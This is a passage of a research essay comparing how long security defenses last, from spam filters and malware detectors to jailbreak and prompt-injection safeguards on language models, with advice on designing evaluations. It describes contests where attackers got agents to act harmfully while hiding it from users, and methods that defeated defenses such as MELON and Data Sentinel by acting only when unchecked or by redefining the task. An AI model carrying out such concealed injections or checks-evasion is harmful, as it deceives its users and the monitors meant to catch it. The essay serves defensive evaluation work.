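The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario. These results show how quickly a model fails against an attacker who already has a collection of successful attacks, and an attacker starting from nothing would need longer.

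Many attacks worked on more than one model. Those that beat the most robust models usually beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed each time, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and a third of them on Llama 3.3 70B. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organizers, puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. The 22 models therefore provide fewer than 22 independent observations of how long a safeguard lasts.

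### Newer models and old attacks

In the 2025 results, newer models were not consistently more robust than older ones. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.6%) than on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.8%), but slightly more often on GPT-4.5 (2.6%) than on the older and much smaller GPT-4o (2.4%). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also compared robustness with release dates and found only limited progress.

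Gray Swan's next large contest on agents used only indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and usually keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

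Claude Opus 4.5 survived 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, whereas no model had survived any scenario in the 2025 challenge. But the new task was harder for attackers, and they made far fewer attempts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000, or some 320 per scenario, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning faced about 110,000 in 2025, or 2,500 per scenario. Testing of the 24 unbroken scenarios ended after at most two weeks and a few hundred attempts each, so how much longer they would have lasted is unknown. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers were still succeeding at about the same rate when the contest closed.

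Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the later Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison is biased toward the newer model, because some of the attacks had originally beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none had come from Gemini 3 Pro. But the organizers took at most nine attacks per model from each of the 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of these worked on it again, the other attacks would have succeeded at least 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model therefore did resist these attacks better, though the replay can't show whether it would also resist attacks written for it.

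Replayed attacks also vary greatly in strength. The set includes 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the set comes from the less robust models, so a developer could get a good score by stopping weak attacks. A separate score for the 44 strongest would be more informative but much noisier.

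The organizers plan to hold the contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced another challenge in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. Because the scenarios and models will change together, success rates from successive contests will be as hard to compare as the headline scores of the ASVspoof editions.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

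The UK AISI's two measurements of expert time, 10 minutes and more than 7 hours, come from tests using requests related to biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as safety training and separate models that monitor conversations, and to developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system, and these produce useful answers with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The extra hours therefore delay attackers but do little to limit what a successful attacker can get.

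The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two systems, not two versions of one safeguard, and it depends heavily on which systems are chosen. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, reports that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak while others took about five hours. Comparing different developers' models could therefore show a tenfold difference even among models available at the same time.

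Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". Testers also become more skilled, because they develop more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the same people tested both systems, they had more experience by the second test, so the increase in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. The first test used a publicly known attack, which biases the comparison toward overstating the improvement.

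Later results don't continue the trend. If the time had again increased 40-fold in six months, it would have gone from seven hours to about 280 for the next system. In 2026 the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's test set, including tasks that an agent carries out in several steps. Because these requests concerned cyberattacks rather than biology, the result doesn't show that progress has stopped, but it does show that a jailbreak in one area can take less time than a jailbreak in another area took a year earlier.

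*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers looked for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of breaking those two is known only to be more than the testers spent on them. The gap between the four is still large for models in use at the same time.

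### Robustness figures in system cards

Developers publish their own measurements in the system cards that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. If a developer runs the same attacks on each new model, the scores form one column of a cross-edition table.

A score in such a series can rise because a model was trained on the attacks used to test it. Gray Swan gave the companies that sponsored the 2025 challenge all of its attack data so that they could test their next models. If a company also trained a model on those attacks, the model's score would be weak evidence of its resistance to new ones. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse a fixed set of known attacks, and their own results for GPT-5 Mini show that a 0% attack success rate on such a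 set may mean little.

System cards can also be misleading because safeguards don't cover all topics equally. Davies describes models that look very robust in their system cards, but users quickly post harmful output from them on some other subject.

Safeguards may also change after testing. OpenAI updated its protections several times after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced, and no comparable figure exists for the new ones.

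### Investment or general capability

The UK AISI believes that the robustness of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. It does not expect safeguards to improve automatically as models get smarter and better at recognizing manipulation.

The institute bases this partly on the 2025 challenge. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success in their contest, which also gives an R² of about 0.1.

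Neither result rules out a stronger link. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. GPQA also measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to tell a user's request from an injected command. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest. Capability may help when the safety training is similar, or Anthropic may have put more work into protecting its strongest model.

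Comparisons within a single model are more convincing because capability stays the same. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Davies attributes the difference to the developer's dedicated work on biology. The institute notes that a category with few legitimate uses can also be easier to defend, since the developer can block more requests without annoying ordinary users, and this may explain part of the gap.

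The re-test of the 12 defenses also suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more to resisting attacks than the model's general capability. The search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, but at least 89% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defense in the table except PIGuard. GPT-5 Mini is a smaller, cheaper model, so greater capability probably doesn't explain its lower rate.

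Extra reasoning has not reliably helped either. In the 2025 challenge, attacks succeeded slightly less often with extra reasoning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.5% instead of 1.6%) but slightly more often on OpenAI's o3-mini (4.7% instead of 4.2%). Greater capability can even help attackers, who can get past a weaker monitoring model by using a language or code that only the more capable model understands.

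None of these studies measures investment directly. Developers don't publish what they spend on each safeguard, and the institute's view rests partly on its work with them. Observers who infer heavy investment from a model's robustness risk circular reasoning. A better test would have equally skilled attackers try to break one model before and after its developer adds each safeguard.

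## How the cases compare, and why some defenses last longer

Each field measures durability differently, so readers need the conditions behind each estimate to interpret it. Language models have two rows because the email contest and the expert tests measured different things.

| Defense | What attackers could see | Time between tests | Best lifetime estimate | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
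| SpamAssassin's rules | Everything, because the filter is free to download | 9 months to nearly 3 years | Half the rules gone after 8 months in the early releases and about 45 in the last | Little, because maintainers also remove rules that still work |
| Fake-speech detectors | Nothing, though attack builders could use stand-ins | 2 to 3 years | Half-life of more than nine years, compared with guessing | Little, because nobody attacked the entrants and guessing is a weak baseline |
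| Windows malware detectors | Full copies in 2019, mostly just answers later | 1 year | At most a month, and 741 queries, before one team beat every detector of 2020 | Fairly well as an upper limit, but the team had built one of the detectors |
| Image classifiers | Usually full copies | No schedule | Under a year for most re-tested defenses, but 94% of the gain left after three years for adversarial training | Little as calendar time, because researchers chose what to attack and when |
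| Detectors for an email assistant | How most defenses worked, and how far each attempt got | About 2.5 months | Five-month half-life for one classifier's recall, and 89 to 506 submissions before a team's first success | Little for the half-life, which rests on two observations, and more for the ranking by effort |
| Safeguards of commercial language models | The model's replies | About 6 months | 10 minutes to more than 7 hours of expert work | Moderately, but the figures come from two systems and one topic |

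### Why there is no single half-life

The estimates range from ten minutes to more than nine years, partly because they measure different events. Even a single detector's lifetime depends on which event is measured. The text classifier in the email contest had a half-life of about five months, measured by the share of attacks it caught, but the teams that beat it needed only 89 submissions on average, which a determined team could send in a day.

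A half-life also implies steady decline, which few of the defenses showed. Many image defenses failed completely as soon as someone attacked them properly, while adversarial training lost almost nothing. Two Android malware detectors got worse and then partly recovered. MaryTTS, an old speech synthesizer, fooled detectors that had never encountered anything like it, but better-trained detectors in the same edition caught it easily.

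Estimated half-lives also tend to be longer when more time passes between tests. SpamAssassin's rules had a half-life of roughly one release, whether the next release came after nine months or almost three years. The email contest, which had the shortest interval, produced one of the shortest half-lives, and the speech challenges produced the longest. Some of this pattern comes from the way half-lives are measured, because a loss isn't recorded until the next test.

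It helps to divide a defense's lifetime into two parts:

lifetime = wait until a serious attempt + effort needed / effort spent per month.

Two equally strong defenses can last for very different lengths of time, depending on how soon someone attacks them. An expert broke the honeypot defense for image classifiers in two and a half hours, so almost all of its lifetime passed before the expert started. The 2020 contest for malware detectors supplied attackers on the first day.

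### Access to the defense

Attackers could query or inspect the defenses that fell within hours or weeks. The builders of the ASVspoof attacks could not query or inspect the entrants' detectors. This suggests that secrecy makes defenses last longer, but comparisons within the contests suggest that its effect is much smaller.

In the 2020 malware contest, CUJO AI gave attackers a full copy of only one of the three detectors, the baseline. Their files evaded it far more often than the other two. But secrecy wasn't the only advantage of PEberus, the winning detector, which used many of the same features as the baseline and added several layers of protection. One team still evaded all three detectors with every sample, after practicing on its own models.

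The 2021 edition added a contest in evading phishing detectors. According to CUJO AI, which built the detectors for the event, four contestants got perfect scores, and most contestants needed only 5 to 8 queries per successful evasion.

Secrecy didn't help much in the email contest either. The organizers told participants how the defenses worked and pointed them to papers or downloadable versions where these existed. The exception was Prompt Shields, a commercial text classifier whose workings and training data Microsoft kept private. It was the easiest detector to beat, while TaskTracker, whose design is published, took almost twice as many submissions to beat.

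Nasr and colleagues measured the value of inside knowledge more directly with MELON, the defense that runs an agent a second time with a harmless request. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, their automated search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, and 76% even with no information about it. Adversarial training is even stronger evidence that secrecy doesn't explain why some defenses last, since researchers have had full copies of the hardened networks for years.

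### Letting each side adapt

Contests can't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the attackers, defenses and rules differ in many ways at once. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) ran experiments that controlled whether each side could adapt.

The attacker wants an image classifier to mislabel a picture, for example to label a truck as an airplane, and sees only the label the classifier returns for each query. The attack starts with a real picture of an airplane and gradually makes it more like the picture of the truck while the classifier still labels it "airplane". On CIFAR-10, the two images start about 20 units apart, with distance measured as in randomized smoothing and color values from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if it gets within 3 units of the truck picture in at most 5,000 queries.

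The defense stores queries it has flagged as hostile. If a new query closely resembles the latest of these, the classifier returns its second-ranked label instead of its first. This misleads the attacker without revealing that the defense has reacted.

Each side either kept its settings fixed or tuned them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Attackers tuned settings such as the size of their steps, and defenders tuned how similar a query had to be before the classifier gave a false answer. The researchers used two existing attacks: BAGS, a random search, and HopSkipJump, which uses many small tests to estimate the direction of the boundary between two labels. The table gives the success rates in percent for a classifier without adversarial training, over the same 100 pairs of pictures.

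| Attack | Defense | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | None | 5 | 100 |
| Adaptive | None | 100 | 100 |
| Default settings | Fixed | 0 | 7 |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 93 | 85 |
| Default settings | Adaptive | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | Trained, then frozen | 30 | 2 |
| Trained, then frozen | Adaptive | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | Adaptive, best case for the attacker | 5 | 23 |
| Adaptive | Adaptive, best case for the defender | 0 | 1 |

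HopSkipJump always succeeded without a defense, so its rise from 7% to 85% against the fixed defense shows how much adaptation helped it get around that defense. The defense first lowered the attack's success by 93 percentage points, but after adaptation it lowered it by only 15, for a retained gain of 16%, although no time had passed. The rise for BAGS, from 0% to 93%, is harder to interpret because its default settings were poor, and tuning raised its success from 5% to 100% even without a defense.

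The side that adapted last had an advantage. Attackers had some success against a fixed defense, but none when they stopped adapting and the defender continued. From the sixth row on, attackers could also transform their images to disguise the similarity between queries, so the adaptive defense withstood better-equipped attackers than the fixed one had faced.

A defense tuned against one attack was still vulnerable to another. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tried OARS, a published method for adapting attacks to this type of defense. Its version of HopSkipJump succeeded 50% of the time against the already trained defense and 5% of the time after they retrained the defense against it. On MNIST's handwritten digits, adaptive attackers did better against the frozen defense than on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 39% and 36%.

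On CIFAR-10, adaptive attacks still succeeded 100% of the time against adversarial training alone, but they were allowed to change a picture by up to 3 units, which is too much for the success rate to show the training's effect. The training nearly doubled the average change HopSkipJump needed, from 0.39 to 0.73 units.

These experiments probably understate what people can do, because the programs could only adjust tools the researchers had given them, while a human attacker could invent a new method. This type of defense also doesn't protect against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier and so doesn't need to query it.

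### Traces of past attacks

Some detectors rely on marks that earlier attacks happened to leave, which a new attack may lack, as with the weak results on MaryTTS. Other detectors look for something an attack can't easily avoid, such as its effect on the system.

The email contest allows a fairly direct comparison of two detectors. Prompt Shields, which examines an email's wording, caught a smaller share of attacks in the second phase than in the first, while TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity, caught a larger share. *LLMail-Inject* tested TaskTracker with three underlying models, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 90%, from 95% to 99%, and from 88% to 99.8%. At the settings used, neither detector flagged any of the organizers' harmless synthetic emails.

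PEberus shows the value and limits of this approach. *Against All Odds* describes one PEberus component whose malware score can only rise as it finds more features in a file, so padding malware with pieces of legitimate software can't make it look safer to that component. One contestant used a genetic algorithm to add such padding and got no files past PEberus. Another added homemade digital signatures and got 18% of the files past it.

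The attack that beat PEberus encrypted the malware instead. Encrypted malware has to decrypt itself before it can do harm, but PEberus couldn't detect the decryption because it never ran the files.

An attack may also hide its effects only while the defense is checking for them. MELON's second run asks the agent for a summary. Nasr and colleagues exploited this with injections that told any system summarizing the file to ignore the malicious instructions, so the agent misbehaved only in the real run. Another defense, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign that the text has changed the model's task. The researchers got past this check every time with text that redefined the task.

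Adversarial training fits the explanation well, because it searches for the most harmful change within a limit instead of looking for signs of known attacks. Of the four explanations, this one fits the cases best. However, once we know which defenses survived, it is easier to say which signs attackers can't avoid. TaskTracker's success also covers only two rounds of one contest.

### Breadth of training data

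Varied training data helps a detector catch unfamiliar attacks that nobody designed to fool it. Wang and colleagues reported that the best teams in ASVspoof 5 did far better when they could use outside data and pretrained speech models.

Training a model on attacks helps much less against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested three language model defenses whose designers had trained models on a mixture of rule-based and computer-optimized attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark and 96% of the time with an adaptive search. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case they tried. Many of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system's operator.

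Research on image classifiers had already produced the same result. Training on a fixed set of attacks soon fails, while adversarial training has held up because it generates new attacks against the current network at every step. Attacks aimed at the current defense seem to matter more than a large collection of old ones.

Old examples are still useful because some attackers keep using old methods. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter designed for a single, evolving opponent may let old spam through, and suggest combining old filters with new ones.

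### What attackers stood to gain

Greater rewards should attract more attackers and bring a serious attempt sooner, but they don't necessarily give an attacker a reason to beat one particular defense. Suppose a spammer mails 200 million addresses, sells a $50 product to one recipient in 100,000, and earns a 25% commission, for an income of $25,000. A filter that protects a tenth of those addresses costs the spammer at most $2,500, which may not justify developing a new method. This could be why some spam stayed common long after SpamAssassin had begun to catch it.

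Contest organizers can direct attackers toward difficult targets. In the email contest, they based prizes on each level's difficulty and the order in which teams solved it, and they ran a live leaderboard. In the first phase, teams could try the data-theft scenario on GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses combined, and about one in six of those that tried succeeded. Nobody beat the combination on that model during the five-week second phase, but that phase left out the data-theft scenario.

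Prizes can also reward something other than breaking the strongest defense. In the six-week malware contest of 2021, Microsoft (2021) offered a bonus for the best entry that used and extended Microsoft's own testing tool. Some attackers don't need a prize, such as the researcher who broke the honeypot defense mainly for scientific reasons.

No contest offered different prizes for attacking the same defense, so the effect of prize size is unknown. Prize size probably affects how soon people attack a defense more than how much work the attack takes.

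### Weak first tests and changed data

A skeptic could argue that most of these defenses did not weaken over time. Perhaps their first tests were too easy, or the later tests used different data.

Weak testing explains most failures of image defenses and much of the failure of the 12 language model defenses, since researchers broke them mainly with known techniques. It also explains why SECRET's malware detector did much worse in the 2020 contest than in the team's own test a few weeks earlier.

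The same problem affects whole models. *LLMail-Inject* cites attack success rates of at most 0.2% against GPT-5 on earlier benchmarks for AI agents, but its own replayed attacks succeeded 23% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate was below 5% on the earlier benchmarks and 32% with the replayed attacks. Neither model had changed between the tests.

The fake-speech results are mainly a problem of changed data. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated two reasons why a detector trained on old data might do worse on new data. Write E(a, b) for the equal error rate of a detector trained on dataset a and tested on dataset b. Then

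E(old, new) − E(old, old) = hardness + difference,

where hardness = E(new, new) − E(old, old) and difference = E(old, new) − E(new, new). If the new fakes are harder to detect, even a detector trained on similar fakes will make more errors. If they are merely different, retraining will solve the problem.

The researchers trained four types of detector on the 2019 ASVspoof data. Error rates were 11 to 21 percentage points higher on the 2021 telephone data, although the fakes came from the same attacks. Hardness, meaning how difficult the new data is in itself, accounted for 7 points of the rise for one detector and almost nothing for the other three. On the compressed 2021 data, which included new attacks, error rates rose by 14 to 27 points, with less than 2 points due to hardness. On internet clips of public figures, they rose by 30 to 78 points, essentially all because the clips differed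 from the training data.

The method can detect hardness when it exists. When Müller and colleagues cut the 2019 clips to a quarter of a second, one detector's error rate rose by 33 points, and hardness accounted for 30 of those points.

But "difference" includes new attacks as well as new recording conditions. The researchers split each dataset at random, so the retrained detectors had probably learned from the same speech generators that appeared in the test. Their result shows that retraining would have restored the detectors' performance, but it doesn't rule out changes in the attacks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that the organizers of ASVspoof 5 did not fully disclose how they made the attacks, which makes comparisons across editions even harder.

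The objection is weaker for the first version of Prompt Shields, which had already faced adaptive attackers in the first phase. The mix of attacks changed between phases, but partly because the organizers' blocklist forced attackers to find new wording.

A weak first test can't explain why SpamAssassin's rules became less effective over time either. Many of the spam tricks they targeted became rare, though not necessarily because of SpamAssassin. Android malware detectors also lost accuracy on later apps, but legitimate software had changed along with the malware.

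The expert tests of language model safeguards don't show whether the first system became easier to break over time, because the published comparison includes no later attack on it.

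## How to design safety evaluations that stay informative

Past contests leave much doubt about how long defenses last, largely because organizers changed the attacks, data and rules between editions. Organizations that test AI models now run similar series, and they can avoid much of this doubt by planning the later rounds before they run the first.

### How an evaluation loses information

A safety evaluation is informative if strong defenses would score clearly better than weak ones. Developers can undermine this without intending to cheat, because they keep the changes that improve their scores and so fit their defenses to the test. Test items also leak into training data once people publish or discuss them. Eventually most scores bunch near the best possible result, and the remaining differences are too small to measure. In a safety test, that result is often an attack success rate of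 zero, which even an undefended GPT-5 Mini reached against the static attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this bunching in 60 text benchmarks, which mostly cover abilities such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has observed. For the top five models on each benchmark, they calculated

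R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is near 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the uncertainty, and near 0 when the gap is large. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%. The index is then about 0.70 for a test with 400 questions and 0.16 for one with 10,000. (The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate.)

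Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all factors together. The other was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. Changing how the formula treats test size moved about four in five benchmarks into a different category, usually a neighboring one, so the ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count of 29.

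Leaks can raise scores in a similar way. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant projects in training.

A model that stops every attack in a fixed safety test may have mastered the task, which would be good news, or it may have learned to stop only those attacks. It is therefore risky to conclude from saturation alone that the model has mastered the task.

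A sturdier evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks and adds new ones each round. It also hides some kinds of attack from developers, re-tests old defenses, and reports how much effort the attackers needed.

### The frozen set

A frozen set contains the same attacks in every round, so changes in the score can't come from changes in the attacks. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on successive versions of several models. Ten of the combinations worked as universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model was vulnerable to about as many combinations as its predecessor, or more, so a single total would have hidden the improvement in biology.

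Replaying attacks has the weaknesses that appeared with LLMail-Inject, and some attacks also don't work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models they had beaten, some failed. Evaluators should therefore measure the starting success rate of a frozen set of attacks instead of assuming it is 100%.

Evaluators also need to keep the grading constant. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people had labeled. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the measured 75% that FAR.AI requires before it calls a jailbreak universal. A better grader in the next round would find more universal jailbreaks even if no model had changed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends keeping every prompt and response in order, with the labels. Evaluators who do this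 can regrade old responses with the new grader.

### Fresh attacks each round

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed in early 2025 how much newly written attacks can change a result. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters prompt injections during ordinary tasks. The agent ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted existing attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

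CAISI and the UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some tasks in one simulated workplace and scored them on other tasks there, so an attack that worked only on the development tasks would score poorly. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, although they weren't designed for those.

Dynabench, a platform from 2021, applies the same idea to ordinary language tests. People write examples meant to fool a current model, and those examples go into the next test. Akhtar and colleagues think this kind of renewal helps a benchmark last, but their evidence is a few cases, not a statistical comparison.

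Organizers also have to choose which model the new attacks should target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. A small team therefore learns most by attacking the most robust model. But ranking models on those attacks puts the targeted model at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison needs attacks written for each competitor.

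Keeping evaluations informative costs money. The Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes, and CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. AI systems that break defenses without human help should make new attacks cheaper.

Testers can also run fewer attempts by screening attacks before testing them fully. Running all of FAR.AI's 1,500 attack combinations on 360 harmful requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI first tried each combination on 40 requests, eight from each of five areas, which took 240,000 attempts. It continued testing a combination in an area only if the combination worked on at least four of that area's eight requests. This screening loses little accuracy, because a combination that the graders would score at 75% overall has less than a 3% chance of failing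 it.

### Attack families that developers have not seen

Developers can train a model on any attack they have seen, so organizers need to withhold some. They should put each family of similar attacks entirely in the public data or entirely in the hidden test, rather than splitting individual attacks at random. In the Gray Swan contest, 63 of the successful attacks were near copies of one template, which worked on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A random split would have left copies of this template in both the public data and the hidden test. A model that had learned to recognize the template would have done well on the hidden test without being any better at resisting unfamiliar attacks.

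The ASVspoof 5 organizers used different speech generators for training and evaluation. Gray Swan does something similar with attacks on language models, giving each company only the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. It shares the full set only with the UK AISI and CAISI. A company therefore doesn't see the attacks on its rivals' closed models, though it may know other attacks from the same families.

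Secrecy has not clearly helped benchmarks. The four private benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were about as saturated as the 56 public ones, but four are too few to show that secrecy is useless. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to keep something secret only if they can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Evaluators also need secrets they can easily replace, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the attacks to its developer's servers. After a round or two, evaluators could release the hidden attack families to all developers and prepare new ones.

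Publishing attacks lets other researchers check the results, but it also gives criminals working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but only 95 attacks, all of which worked on the open model Qwen and failed on every closed model. They offer to test other models on the full set. FAR.AI removed details of successful jailbreaks from its public report and gave AI companies the complete version in advance. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request it. Everyone else has to trust the evaluators' counts unless a second organization with access repeats some of the tests.

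### Old defenses on new attacks

The main objection to using fresh attacks every round is that scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Evaluators can answer this objection with a cross-edition table. This one shows attack success rates, in percent, from an invented series.

| | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60 | 80 |
| Round 1 defense | 10 | 40 |
| Round 2 defense | 4 | 20 |

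The newer defense halves the success rate of the round 2 attacks, from 40% with the older defense to 20%. Looking only at the latest defense in each round could make protection seem to have become worse, because attack success rises from 10% to 20%. The older defense has a retained gain of (80 − 40) / (60 − 10), or 80%.

This only works if old defenses still run, and most of the image defenses that Carlini and colleagues tried to revive did not. Evaluators of a commercial model depend on its developer, who may withdraw the model or change the filters around it. Developers would need to keep old versions and their filters available to evaluators for at least a few rounds.

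FAR.AI's tests also show why re-testing needs new attacks. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their predecessors (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) all withstood the whole first set of attacks, so those results can't show whether either company's safeguards improved between versions. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses but plans to add them to later versions of its standard.

Developers may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results separately for each major version offered, and reporting how often safeguards block harmless requests.

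### Effort at a fixed budget

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. When CAISI tried attacks with five different malicious goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Evaluators should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and report how many the attackers used.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that such a report give the limits on attempts and the rules for stopping, and that it count failed calls and retries. The report should count queries to the target model separately from queries to the models that write and grade the attacks, because two attacks that get the same number of answers from the target may require very different amounts of computation. Evaluators should also submit each harmful request unchanged, as many times as the attack was allowed to try, because some requests succeed without any attack.

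Compressing effort into one number can hide a lot. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, each successful attack scores

1 − 0.2 × (steps used / steps allowed)²,

and each failure scores zero. A success on the last permitted step still scores 0.8. An attack that always needs the whole budget therefore gets almost the same average as one that succeeds at once on 80% of requests and never on the rest.

*Helpful to a Fault* plots the share of harmful tasks on which an attacker has succeeded after each new strategy, then adds up these shares. Suppose that attackers with ten strategies eventually succeed on 80% of tasks against each of two agents. Against the first agent, they reach 80% with their first strategy, so its total is 10 × 0.8, or 8. Against the second, the share rises by 8 percentage points with each strategy, so its total is 4.4. The final success rates are equal, but attacking the second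 agent takes more effort.

FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of an attack by multiplying the price of an attempt, the number of combinations an attacker tries before finding one that works, and the number of attempts per combination. It estimates that a universal jailbreak for chemical requests on Grok 4.5 costs $102 if the attacker first screens combinations cheaply, and $719 if the attacker tests each one in full. Because companies can change their prices, a series of evaluations should also report the number of attempts.

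The attacker's skill matters even more. FAR.AI compared 1,000 random combinations of techniques with 500 that an experienced red teamer built from the same techniques. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (about 2%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the expert's (46%). However, both methods found nearly the same weak spots, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the two vulnerable models and five areas. Comparisons between models may therefore stay valid when the attackers change, even if measurements of the absolute effort needed to break them do not.

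*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for uneven skill by plotting a separate curve for each red teamer, showing how many harmful requests that person got answered after a given number of hours. An average over the whole team could hide one person who succeeds quickly. Evaluators can also re-test an old defense to detect changes in skill between rounds. If the team breaks it in half the time it took in the last round, the attackers or their tools have improved, and the evaluators can allow for this when they judge the new defense.

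### When to test again

The UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating what their safeguards must achieve, describing the safeguards, gathering evidence (partly from outside testers), planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Reassessment is necessary because new jailbreaks can make safeguards inadequate after release. The institute's summary doesn't include a reassessment interval, but a defense's half-life gives a starting point for choosing one.

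If a defense loses the same proportion of its gain every month and has a half-life of h months, the share left after t months is 2^(−t/h). An owner who can tolerate the loss of one fifth should test again when this share reaches 0.8, which happens at

t = h × log2(1.25) ≈ 0.32 × h.

SpamAssassin's rules had half-lives of 10 and 27 months at two of the steps between releases, so they would need a new test after 3.2 and 8.7 months, respectively. Prompt Shields had a half-life of five months in the email contest, so it would need one after about seven weeks.

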